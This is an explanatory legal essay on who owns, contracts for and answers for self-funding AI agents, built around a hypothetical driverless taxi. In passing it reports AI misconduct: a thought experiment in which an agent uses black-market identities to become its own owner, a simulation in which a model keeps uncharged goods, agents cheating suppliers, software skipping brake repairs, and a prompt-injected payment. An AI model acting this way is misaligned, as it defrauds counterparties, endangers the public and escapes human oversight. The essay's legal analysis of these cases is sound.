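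The headline *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) makes the software, Luna, sound more independent than it was. The article reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended the dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. The shop was also not self-funding, since it was still losing money quickly in September.

A mechanic or cleaner who worked for the ownerless taxi would have no such reviewer. If the taxi's software misread a photograph and withheld payment for a repair, the mechanic could complain only to the same software.

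## Who owns the machine and its money

If the taxi doesn't pay a mechanic, the mechanic will want to know who owns the money in its wallet. The private key lets its holder spend the money but does not determine who owns it. Title, the legal term for ownership, is a right that courts enforce and that only a legal person can hold. A thief who copies the key can spend the money without owning it. Similarly, the taxi's software can send money to a charging station but cannot own any, because it is not a legal person.

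### A key as evidence of ownership

Until recently, it was uncertain whether digital tokens could be property. English law traditionally divided personal property into physical objects ("things in possession") and rights that the holder can enforce in court, such as debts ("things in action"), and a crypto token is neither. The Law Commission recommended legislation to confirm a third category (*The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*). The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, became law on 2 December 2025. Under its one operative section, a thing can be property even if it fits neither of the old categories. The law firm Hill Dickinson notes in *Property (Digital Assets) Act 2025* that the Act does not define which digital assets qualify. The Act also contains no rule on who owns a particular token.

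Since 1 July 2026, under the Scottish Parliament's *Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026*, Scots law has presumed that a person who controls a digital asset owns it, unless someone shows otherwise. Control means the ability to start a transfer. According to SPICe Spotlight's *An Introduction to the Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill* (2025), from the Parliament's research service, the original bill required exclusive control. The final Act does not include that requirement.

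The wallet taxi's company keeps a copy of the key, so the law presumes that the company owns the money. A technician who has secretly copied the key can also start a transfer, so the presumption seems to cover the technician too. The company would then need its fare records to prove that it owns the money. If the technician spends the tokens first, a seller who accepts them in good faith and gives something of value in return becomes their owner. A charging station could therefore keep stolen tokens it had accepted for electricity, and the company would have to pursue the technician.

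The presumption applies only to a "person", so it does not cover the ownerless taxi, where only the software can use the key. Somebody may still own the money, but they will have to prove it another way. Stablecoins are harder to classify because the Scottish Act covers only assets that exist independently of the legal system. A stablecoin token moves on a blockchain like a bitcoin, but any claim to exchange it for a dollar is a legal right against the issuer, so courts may have to treat the token and the claim separately.

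### Fares, tyres and code

The first two taxis are easy cases under ordinary property law. The company owns the car and sells the rides, so it owns the fares, just as the owner of a vending machine owns the coins inside. This is true even though the wallet taxi receives the fares at its own address.

The company also owns the parts the taxi buys. For parts firmly attached to the car, the doctrine of accession leads to the same result, because it gives the owner of a thing whatever grows out of it or becomes closely joined to it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) lists examples from American law: a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest to the owner of the money that earned it. Accession is less certain to cover tyres, because a garage can remove them without damage. If the garage's contract lets it keep title until it is paid, it may be able to take them back.

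Commissioned code is the most likely to belong to someone else. Under English and American law, a freelance programmer normally keeps the copyright unless a signed document transfers it. If the taxi pays €900 for an upgrade without such a document, its company probably has permission to use the code, but the programmer can sell the same upgrade to a rival.

The ownerless taxi can acquire tyres and fares in the same way, but they belong to whoever owns the car. It cannot take over a copyright, because one can be transferred only to a legal person.

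### Tax on the fares

The company owes tax on its taxis' profits whether or not it takes the money out of the wallet. The ownerless taxi earns the same fares, but the tax authority has nobody to bill. Fagan fears that this would give ownerless software an unfair advantage. If two programs prepare tax returns equally well and only one has an owner who pays tax, the other can charge less and may take over the market. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan cites, saw that this could tempt owners to give up a program formally but keep using its services.

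The taxi's budget shows roughly how large the advantage is. A 25% profit tax would take €3.75 of its €15 daily surplus before tax, so an ownerless taxi could cut its fares by about 2% and still keep as much as a taxed rival. A 10% sales tax included in the fares would matter more, because it would come to about €16 a day before any deductions, which is more than the whole surplus.

Some apparently ownerless machines would have hidden owners. Fagan describes a creator who hides all links to a program and has it secretly send back its earnings. The creator still receives income, so this is ordinary tax evasion, and the difficulty is finding the evidence. Little tax revenue is at risk so far, since Ling and colleagues estimate that independent x402 trade on Base totaled at most $20.3 million over nine months.

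### How a machine loses its owner

An owner can die, lose the key, abandon the machine or dissolve the company that holds it. The usual results differ between England, a common-law country, and Germany, whose civil code has express rules on ownerless goods.

| Event | Owner afterwards in England | Owner afterwards in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The owner dies | The estate, then the heirs, or the Crown if there are none | The heirs, or the state if there are none |
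| The owner loses the key | The same owner | The same owner |
| The owner abandons the car | Disputed, but a finder has a good claim against everyone except the old owner | Nobody, until someone takes the car as their own |
| The owner dissolves the company | Usually the Crown | The company, until a liquidator has dealt with what it left |

The ownerless taxi's company has been dissolved, so in England the car and the money would usually have passed to the Crown at that moment as *bona vacantia* (ownerless goods). The Crown can refuse property it does not want, such as a car that carries more debt than it is worth. In Germany, a court can appoint a liquidator if assets turn up after a company is removed from the register. The taxi therefore usually has a legal owner in both countries, but it is ownerless in practice because that owner may not know it exists and has no key to its wallet.

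Truly ownerless goods are rarer, because abandonment generally requires an intention to give the thing up. Many legal systems apply a rule of first possession to such goods, so the first person to take control of them becomes the owner. The German rule covers only physical objects. Under it, a passer-by could become the owner of a deliberately abandoned car, but not of the tokens in the car's wallet.

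A lawsuit in New York is now testing whether anyone can claim tokens in this way. *The Lost Bitcoin Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that two companies and a plaintiff using the name Noah Doe want a court to declare 39,069 dormant Bitcoin wallets lost or abandoned. By the firm's figures, the wallets hold about 3.8 million bitcoin. Under New York's lost-property statute, a finder who reports an item and looks for its owner may eventually keep it. The plaintiffs searched the blockchain for inactive wallets, reported them to the police, left messages for the owners on the blockchain and waited 90 days. Galaxy Research, the research arm of a crypto company, considers the legal basis dubious.

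Ian Cohen, a New York lawyer who holds bitcoin, filed a rebuttal in June. According to TFTC's *New York Attorney Files Rebuttal to Defend 3.8M Bitcoin From Abandoned-Property Claim* (2026), Cohen argued that losing a key is not abandonment, that scanning a public ledger does not make someone a finder, and that the legislature wrote the statute for physical objects. Some of the wallets have also turned out to be still in use. EconoTimes' *New York Lawsuit Lists Bitcoin (BTC) Address That Sent 75 BTC* (2026) describes a listed address, created in 2011, that moved 75 bitcoin on 16 November. The transfer does not show who made it, and the case is undecided.

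Even if the plaintiffs win, their method would miss the ownerless taxi, because its wallet pays for electricity every night and so appears to have an active owner. States have a separate claim to unclaimed property, but it may not apply to the taxi either. Blockchain News reports that New York treats digital currency as abandoned after five years without activity, but mainly where a licensed company holds it. The rule might apply to a forgotten account at an exchange, but probably not to currency controlled by a key in sealed hardware.

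### Code that nobody can own: *Van Loon*

An American appeals court has gone further and held that some software cannot be property at all, at least under one statute. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that pools many users' deposits. Each user later withdraws the same amount to a new address, so outsiders cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency, and in 2022 the US Treasury put it on the sanctions list. Its developers had given up control of the pool contracts in 2020, when they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants and made at least 20 contracts impossible for anyone to change or remove.

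Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over its sanctions and won. Willett (2024) wrote the opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* for three judges of the Fifth Circuit. The 1977 sanctions statute lets the President block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett gave the word its ordinary meaning, something a person can own, and treated the right to exclude others as essential to ownership. Nobody can exclude anyone from Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts, and the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money even under the sanctions. Willett therefore concluded that the contracts were not property and that the Treasury had no power to block them.

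The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner, who can change its stock, unplug it or destroy it, whereas Tornado Cash's developers could do nothing to the pool contracts.

On this reasoning, the taxi's car is clearly property, even if nobody claims it, because an owner could lock it in a garage. The tokens in its wallet are probably property too. The Treasury lists money as an example of property, and Willett accepted that people can own everything on that list. Whoever holds the key to an ordinary wallet can also stop everyone else from spending the tokens in it.

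The ruling is most relevant to a smart-contract wallet that nobody can alter. Its program might not be property under the sanctions statute, but the tokens inside could still be. The Scottish Act leads to a similar division for a different reason. It requires that spending a digital asset leave the spender unable to spend it again, which is true of a token but not of a public program that anyone can run repeatedly. A key in sealed hardware, which *Van Loon* did not involve, is a harder case because only the taxi's software, and no person, can exclude others from the money.

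Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Levy, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a comment on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, argues that the ruling also prevents the Treasury from banning Bitcoin under the same powers, because nobody controls the Bitcoin network. That may be right about the network, but individual coins could still have owners. The Treasury, by contrast, asked the lower court in March 2025 to limit the judgment to the unchangeable contracts, according to the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for decentralised finance. Willett had expressly left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the government could sanction.

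The US Department of the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the court. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory* reports that the lower court still set the sanctions aside and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing them. The decision interprets a federal sanctions law and does not change any US state's property law, so it would not stop a dead owner's heirs from claiming a taxi or its money.

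### The Orphan AI

Fagan's article is the fullest attempt to apply property law to software that earns money by itself. Fagan imagines a company, Parent, Inc., with a program called Orphan AI that looks for gaps between existing patents and suggests inventions to fill them. Parent tells the program to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the program keeps some of the inventions secret, sets up a company called Orphan, Inc. and sells medical software based on them.

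Current law would probably not let a program set up a company that no person owns or manages, so Fagan assumes for the sake of argument that it could. Parent would still own the new business through accession. The closest comparison is goods made from two people's materials, which belong to whoever supplied the more valuable part. Orphan AI did most of the later work, but it could not have done any of it without Parent.

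Fagan considers an argument for the program, drawn from the philosopher David Hume, but rejects it on economic grounds. Hume listed several ways to decide which part of a combined thing matters most. One was which part has the more "separate and independent" existence, a test that could favour the program. But if Parent could lose whatever its software created, it would invest less in such software. Dividing the profits between Parent and the program would also weaken the incentive to invest.

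When nobody can trace the software to its creator, Fagan would assign ownership according to where it runs. A program on a private server that only one firm uses would go to that firm, since it almost certainly came from there. On a large cloud service, Fagan would apply first possession and give the program to the first person to break its encryption and take control, because the cloud company did nothing to attract it and has no special reason to improve it. The new owner would then owe the taxes. If capturing a harmful program costs more than it is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

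A serious practical problem with this plan is that a hacker often cannot tell an ownerless program from one whose owner values privacy. The New York case shows how easily people can mistake silence for abandonment. PYMNTS's *Dormant Bitcoin Address Reawakens During Crypto Lawsuit* (2026) describes an address that sent $1.88 million in July, its first outgoing payment since August 2011. A prize for breaking in first would encourage attacks on owned wallets too. Fagan acknowledges that anti-hacking laws currently forbid such captures and would have to change. A bounty could also tempt people to release programs so they can recapture them.

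Fagan would apply first possession to an untraceable program whose parent company had dissolved, so whoever captured it first would own it. Fagan sees no benefit in making the government the default owner, because officials without competitors would have little reason to hurry and could not control the program until somebody had captured it. English law already makes the Crown the default owner of a dissolved company's property, but the two approaches are compatible because the Crown could keep the title and pay a reward to whoever recovered the property.

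A taxi is also easier to trace than a program in the cloud. It has a number plate, a chassis number and usually an entry in a vehicle register, so an investigator could probably find the dissolved company and, through it, the current legal owner.

### Feral agents and the heir who does not exist

Hu and Fangting call software that has outlived its owner "feral" and compare it with animals. The law generally treats a wild animal as nobody's property until someone captures it, whereas a farm animal has an owner who is responsible for the harm it does. Feral animals fall between the two, and governments decide case by case how to treat them. Hu and Fangting note that American law protects wild mustangs as heritage, while officials try to eradicate feral pigs. Free-ranging cats in the United States kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year because they are good hunters. A program that is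 good at earning money could similarly do harm while working as designed.

The comparison with feral animals suggests that governments could forbid owners from abandoning agents, reward people who capture them, cut them off from services they need, or protect the harmless ones. The comparison is weakest when a government wants to destroy an agent as a last resort, because it can kill feral pigs but may be unable to delete a program from a blockchain.

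To explore the first policy, Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, ERC-42424, dated 20 February 2035. It requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, a register of deaths notifies the system and the heir can claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, a community of verified humans votes on a new owner. If too few people vote, the agent goes to a common pool. The standard extends a real proposal, ERC-7878, which lets the owner of a digital token record a will.

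They then tried to break the standard, using language models to help play both the designers and the attackers. The first weakness was the death register. An attacker could bribe officials to certify a living owner as dead and then take the owner's agents, or hide a real death and keep collecting the profits. An heir who wanted to inherit sooner would have a reason to murder the owner. The designers responded by adding witnesses, waiting periods and identity checks, which brought back the institutions that blockchains were supposed to replace.

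The agent itself carried out the last attack. It bought identity documents on the black market, hired people to pass the biometric checks, and registered an invented person as the one who would inherit it. When its owner died, the agent in effect became its own owner, although the register showed a verified human.

This is a thought experiment, and nobody has seen an agent do it. Still, each failure follows from the standard's real dependence on a computer network to determine who is dead and who is human. Compliance would also be voluntary, since a developer who wanted an ownerless agent could leave the standard out.

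Courts and civil registries also make mistakes about deaths and identities, but a judge can summon a supposed heir and reverse a fraudulent transfer of a car. Hu and Fangting leave open whether an heir could refuse to inherit an agent. Ordinary inheritance law usually allows heirs to refuse, and someone who inherited a taxi with worn brakes and unpaid repair bills might well do so.

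## Who is bound by a contract that a machine makes

Suppose the wallet taxi stops at a charging station. The station's software offers 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity for €20, the taxi's software accepts, and the taxi pays. Nobody at either company saw the terms. In the United States and many other countries, this is still an ordinary contract between the taxi's company and the station's operator.

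### Statutes on "electronic agents"

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law offered to the states in 1999, covers contracts made by machines. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions (reproduced in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*).

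An electronic agent in this sense is a tool, despite the name. Section 9 of the Act attributes an electronic order to a person if it was the act of that person or their software. The station's operator can prove the link in any way, for example by showing that the payment came from the company's wallet.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also applies in New York to interstate and foreign commerce. Under the Act, a court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The wallet taxi's actions easily meet this condition because its company put it on the road to buy and sell.

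The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. It is a template with no force until a country enacts it. The UN Information Service (2024) described it as covering AI, smart contracts and dealings between machines. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Under article 7, any procedure the parties agreed on determines to whom the software's action is attributed. If they agreed on none, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

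In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists facts that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the purchase. For the wallet taxi, all three point to the company, not the firm that wrote the software. The company cannot deny that a purchase was its own just because it did not know about it or did not expect the result.

### Why the taxi is not an agent in the legal sense

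Agency law governs when one person can bind another. Under the *Restatement*'s definition, which Desai (2026) quotes, each side must be a "person". The commentary on section 1.04, which defines that term, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a program cannot be an agent or a principal. The taxi therefore cannot act as its company's agent, as an employee could, or appoint a mechanic as its own.

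*AI Agents are not ready* argues that agency law fits AI systems poorly for reasons beyond its definitions. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape what an AI system does. A human agent also owes the principal loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. The paper argues that AI systems cannot fulfil these duties and that the threat of a lawsuit does not deter them. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying problems, such as software that has information its user lacks. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

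The difference between an agent and a tool matters when the taxi exceeds its instructions. Suppose the company sets a limit of €30 per charge and the taxi agrees to pay €60. If a human driver had done this, the company could argue that the driver had no authority and that it had never led the station to think otherwise. With software, the company starts in a weaker position, because UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. The €30 limit would probably not protect the company if the station could not have known about it.

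A cap built into the wallet may not limit the company's debt either. If a smart contract blocks any payment above €30 but the station has supplied €60 worth of electricity under a valid contract, the company still owes the rest. *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability*, in the newsletter digitalbytes, contrasts this with Roman law, under which the head of a household could give a dependant a fund to trade with. Creditors could sometimes recover only from that fund, but could recover more if the head had ordered the deal or appointed the dependant to run a business. A modern wallet does not limit its owner's debts in this way. The taxi company's shareholders have limited liability because they own a company, and the wallet gives them no further protection.

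### A price 250 times too high

The best-known dispute over a bad bargain between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there with its own software. In April 2017 the following happened:

1. Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers. The program lost access to outside prices, and few offers remained.
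2. Quoine's system calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans of ether, a cryptocurrency. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.
3. B2C2's software had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, so that it could keep running when there were too few offers to calculate from. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.
4. The exchange matched the orders in 13 trades. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin.

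Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the statement was not part of the contract, which described completed orders as irreversible.

Quoine's other main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known and behaved unconscionably. But neither side's staff knew about these trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

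B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the majority examined the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to exploit that. The programmer, a director of B2C2, had chosen the fallback price mainly to protect the company from unexpected events, so the trades stood. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about the price itself.

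WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that the appeal court widened the test to include anything the programmer learned up to the moment of the contract. The trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software. Under the wider test, someone who discovers a profitable flaw and leaves the program running can lose the profit.

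One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, writing, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords." He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades and their circumstances. B2C2 itself reacted the next morning with an email about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades because the parties could still do so without harming anyone else.

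The same error at the charging station would raise the price from 40 cents to €100 per kilowatt-hour, and the bill from €20 to €5,000. Suppose the station's software uses €100 as a fallback when its price feed fails, and the taxi's software accepts because the battery is nearly empty. The outcome depends on the test:

| Test | What the court would ask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in *Quoine* | Did the station's programmer know that only a mistaken buyer would accept, and mean to profit? | The company owes €5,000 if the fallback had an honest purpose |
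| Mance's dissent | Would a reasonable trader have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong? | The court sets the sale aside, if it can do so fairly |
| Article 8 of the Model Law | Was the taxi's acceptance something its company could not reasonably have expected, and should the station's operator have known that? | The operator cannot rely on the acceptance |

Article 8 is optional, so a country can adopt the rest of the Model Law without it. Electricity is also harder to return than bitcoin, so under Mance's approach, a court might make the company pay the normal €20 for what it used.

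### Software that sets its own strategy

The majority's test suits a fallback price that somebody typed into a program, but it is much harder to apply to a language model whose only instruction is to buy electricity cheaply. The model's developer has never heard of the charging station, and the taxi's company chose a goal but no prices. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

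The hardest case is one in which the software itself detects the other side's mistake and exploits it. Andon Labs reported something close to this in its vending simulation, where GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged for. If a taxi's software detected that a charging station had misplaced a decimal point in its price and sent the taxi back every night, its written reasoning might record the discovery. But if only human knowledge counts, the company keeps the cheap electricity because no human knew of the mistake.

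The wider time frame partly closes this gap. A company that reads the taxi's records and lets the visits continue has the necessary knowledge. The Singapore court also treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge, so a company could not safely refuse to read the records. But a company that simply never checks might still do better than a careful one, which creates a bad incentive.

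UNCITRAL's working group considered adding a rule on state of mind to the Model Law. One suggestion was to infer a person's intentions from the system's design and the circumstances in which the person deployed it. The group left the matter to judges, partly because national laws differ so much.

Mance's question and article 8 seem more likely to remain workable for this kind of software, because a court can use them without finding a programmer who foresaw the deal. But they provide less certainty. A seller that has already resold the goods needs to know that the sale will stand, and judges may disagree about which prices are absurd and which are merely bad.

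Businesses can avoid some of this by agreeing on rules in advance. The taxi's company and a charging network could agree to cancel any sale above €2 per kilowatt-hour. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms for automated dealings, drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them as of the May draft. Such terms help less when the taxi buys from a new seller.

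### Who bears the first loss

A payment can be disputed even when the contract is valid. Under section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a passenger who mistakenly books ten rides instead of one can cancel if the booking software gave no chance to correct the error, the passenger reports it promptly, and the extra rides have not been used. This rule covers only mistakes by humans, so general contract law applies if the passenger's AI assistant books the ten rides.

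Manipulated software is a harder problem. Suppose a false taxi listing contains hidden text that makes the assistant send $500 from the passenger's bank account. In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic payments, but usually not against payments that a swindler persuaded them to make. Jaupi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Move Money*, quotes the lawyer Chanté Eliaszadeh on two ways to read such a case. The payment may be unauthorised, because the attack resembles the theft of a password, or authorised, because the passenger gave the assistant access to the account. Eliaszadeh knew of no court or regulator that had decided which reading is correct.

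The wallet taxi's company could not use Regulation E, because the rule covers consumers' accounts. If a thief uses a fake charging station to trick the taxi into sending a "deposit", no bank can reverse the payment. The company has a claim against the thief, but it must find the thief first.

Providers' terms also tend to leave the first loss with the user. Under Coinbase's terms for AgentKit, a toolkit for building agents that hold wallets, an agent's actions "are not acts of Coinbase". But Eliaszadeh told Jaupi that a company could still be liable for negligence if it released an agent without reasonable safeguards or ignored known security risks. The terms bind only those who accept them, and the charging station's operator did not accept them. Still, the operator has little reason to sue Coinbase when the taxi's company is the buyer.

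A purchase can be wrong even when the software stays within its limits and the seller delivers. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of an assistant that keeps to a $5,000 holiday budget but books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. A signed AP2 mandate could prove what the user authorised, but not that the software understood it correctly. Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears such losses, for example whoever could have prevented them at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar when it made businesses without chip technology pay for certain kinds of fraud. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, avoids much of the problem for now because the user must approve every purchase.

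### What the charging station can do about the ownerless taxi

When the ownerless taxi buys electricity, there is probably no contract, because the rules that bind the wallet taxi's company have no one to apply to. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a transaction takes place between two or more persons, and the station's operator may be the only one. The E-SIGN Act's condition is also not met if the purchase is not attributable to anyone. Under the Model Law, a court would look for the person using the taxi, but the company that deployed it has gone, and nobody controls its settings or collects its profits. In England, the Crown may hold legal title to the taxi, but it never put the taxi to work.

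That could change if an owner reappeared. An heir who learned about a dead owner's taxi, left it running and took the fares would both control it and benefit from it, so a court could treat the heir as its user.

If the taxi pays before it charges, the missing contract hardly matters to the station, which has its €20. The trouble starts if the station supplies electricity first and the payment then fails. Its operator has a few options, none of them attractive for so small a sum:

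- **Revive the company.** An English court can restore a dissolved company to the register, normally within six years. The law then treats the company as if it had never dissolved, so the taxi's purchases might bind it after all, and the operator could seek payment from the sale of the car.
- **Claim from the car's current owner.** The operator could argue that the owner has gained a charged battery at its expense. A court may be reluctant to charge someone who did not ask for the electricity or know about it.
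- **Hold on to the car.** A garage can often keep a car until somebody pays for the repairs. A charging station usually has no such right, and the taxi may already have driven away.

The sensible course is to demand payment in advance, or a deposit, from any machine whose owner the station cannot identify.

The lack of a contracting party also leaves the taxi's money unprotected and hurts those who deal honestly with the taxi. If the station takes the €20 and supplies nothing, the software cannot sue, and the legal owner may not know there is anything to claim. If the station charges €100 per kilowatt-hour, nobody is there to plead mistake. A passenger who pays €30 for a ride to the airport and is stranded halfway has no one to ask for a refund.

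## Who pays when a self-funding machine causes harm

Unlike a stranded passenger, a pedestrian has no contract for the ride, so an injury claim falls under tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for harm. Suppose the taxi puts off a €1,000 brake repair to save money, fails to stop at a crossing and hits a pedestrian, whose medical care and lost earnings come to €1 million.

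The taxi's software is not a legal person, so the pedestrian has to find a human or an organisation to sue.

| Possible defendant | Usual ground | What the pedestrian must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | Product liability | The car, including its software, was less safe than the public may expect, and this caused the injury |
| Supplier of the driving software or AI model | Product liability | The same about the software |
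| Company that put the taxi to work | Negligence | It took too little care over the brakes, and proper care would have prevented the crash |
| Keeper of the car | Liability without fault in Germany, negligence in many other places | In Germany, that the car's operation caused the injury |
| Garage | Negligence | It inspected or repaired the brakes carelessly |
| Investors | Partnership, or their own negligence | They ran the business together, or took part in the decision that caused the harm |

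### The company that put the taxi to work

For the account taxi and the wallet taxi, the company is the obvious defendant. Every road user owes pedestrians a duty of care, so the dispute would be over whether the company behaved like a reasonable operator. The maintenance log might show a brake warning, a postponed booking and no reply from any human. The company could not defend itself just by saying that the software made the decision, because a court would ask how the company had tested, limited and supervised it. The company's defence would be weak if it had told the software to protect its balance but never made brake repairs compulsory. It would be stronger if the company had set a strict brake rule and the software had evaded it in a way nobody could have foreseen.

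That second defence becomes more plausible the longer a machine runs. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that adapts its strategies and copies itself may eventually behave very differently from how it was designed to. It is then hard to trace a harmful act to any particular person's decision.

Vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs, does not fill this gap. Mackey, the chief legal officer of the technology investor SoftBank, concludes in *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* that the doctrine fails here because it needs a human employee who is primarily responsible, and an autonomous system may act without one. This matters less in the taxi case, where a person may still have been negligent. If a fleet manager ignored the brake warning, the company would be vicariously liable for the manager's negligence. If nobody was watching the warnings, that may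 itself be negligent. The pedestrian loses only if the company took every reasonable precaution.

Some countries let people injured by cars collect compensation without first proving who was at fault. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a car's keeper, whoever controls its use and runs it on their own account, to pay for injuries from its operation even if the keeper is blameless, up to a cap of several million euros. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pay the victim first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

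The garage is probably not liable, because it never received the job. It would be liable only if it had been careless, for example by passing the worn brakes as sound. Shareholders in the taxi company normally lose no more than they invested.

The ownerless taxi's company has been dissolved, but an English court could restore it to the register, and the usual six-year limit does not apply to personal-injury claims. The pedestrian could argue that leaving a working taxi on the road with nobody to maintain it was negligent. In Germany, the company may still exist in law because it has assets left. In either country, the pedestrian might win €1 million, but the company owns only a used car and a wallet containing €5,000.

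### When a skipped repair makes a product defective

The carmaker is more likely to have the money. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, will soon change carmakers' liability in Europe. Both directives make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. The new one expressly covers software, including cloud software, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

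A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Worn brake pads are not a defect by themselves, since all brake pads wear out. The pedestrian has a better argument that the software is defective, because the public may expect a driverless taxi to stop carrying passengers when its brakes are unsafe, however little money it has. The maker would find this hard to rebut if it sold software that could weigh brake repairs against other bills. If the original software prevented the taxi from driving when brake repairs were overdue, and someone later removed that block, the maker would have a good defence.

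The pedestrian must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it had to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the pedestrian only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The European Parliament and Council specify that a claimant can use this rule without explaining the AI system's particular characteristics. The maker can rebut any of the presumptions.

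Disclosure helps the pedestrian less when the taxi has no owner. A defendant only has to hand over evidence at its disposal, and the maker may have no access to records inside sealed hardware. The pedestrian would have a stronger case if safety law required the car to keep a log and the car had no way to keep one, because a court would then presume a defect.

Once the pedestrian has proved a defect, the maker cannot reduce the damages it owes by blaming whoever skipped the repair. Its terms of sale cannot limit what it owes the pedestrian either. If several firms are liable, the pedestrian can claim the full amount from any of them and leave the firms to divide it among themselves.

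The directive has two gaps that matter more for software than for taxis. First, it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, with exceptions for professional property and data, but not purely financial loss. It therefore doesn't cover a stranger's savings lost by an agent in a bad trade, although a program without a body is more likely to lose someone's money than to injure them.

Second, the directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a taxi and sells the taxi is liable for the software's faults, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. If a hobbyist publishes a self-funding agent and strangers run it anonymously, there may be no manufacturer to sue. The Automaton is a less clear case because its code is free but its agents are designed to buy computing from Conway Cloud. A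 court would have to decide whether its release was a commercial activity.

### Updates, learning and the maker's control

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The European Parliament and Council removed this defence where the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, if the cause was within the manufacturer's control.

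Control, in this sense, lasts as long as the maker can supply updates, itself or through another firm, whether or not anyone owns the car. A carmaker that can still send new software to the ownerless taxi can therefore still be liable, even though the operator has gone and nobody can reach the taxi's money. The directive does not oblige makers to provide updates, but it can make them pay if a car becomes unsafe without one. Makers therefore have an incentive to give up their ability to update cars, which could reduce their liability for later defects but might leave the cars more dangerous.

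The carmaker also could not defend itself by showing that the taxi had learned on its own to skip repairs. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they assess its safety. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

The maker might still use the development-risk defence, which applies if even the most advanced knowledge available while the maker controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. That would be hard to argue about skipped repairs. Published simulations already show AI agents cheating suppliers and refusing refunds when they run a business for profit, so a careful maker should at least test whether its taxi neglects safety to save money.

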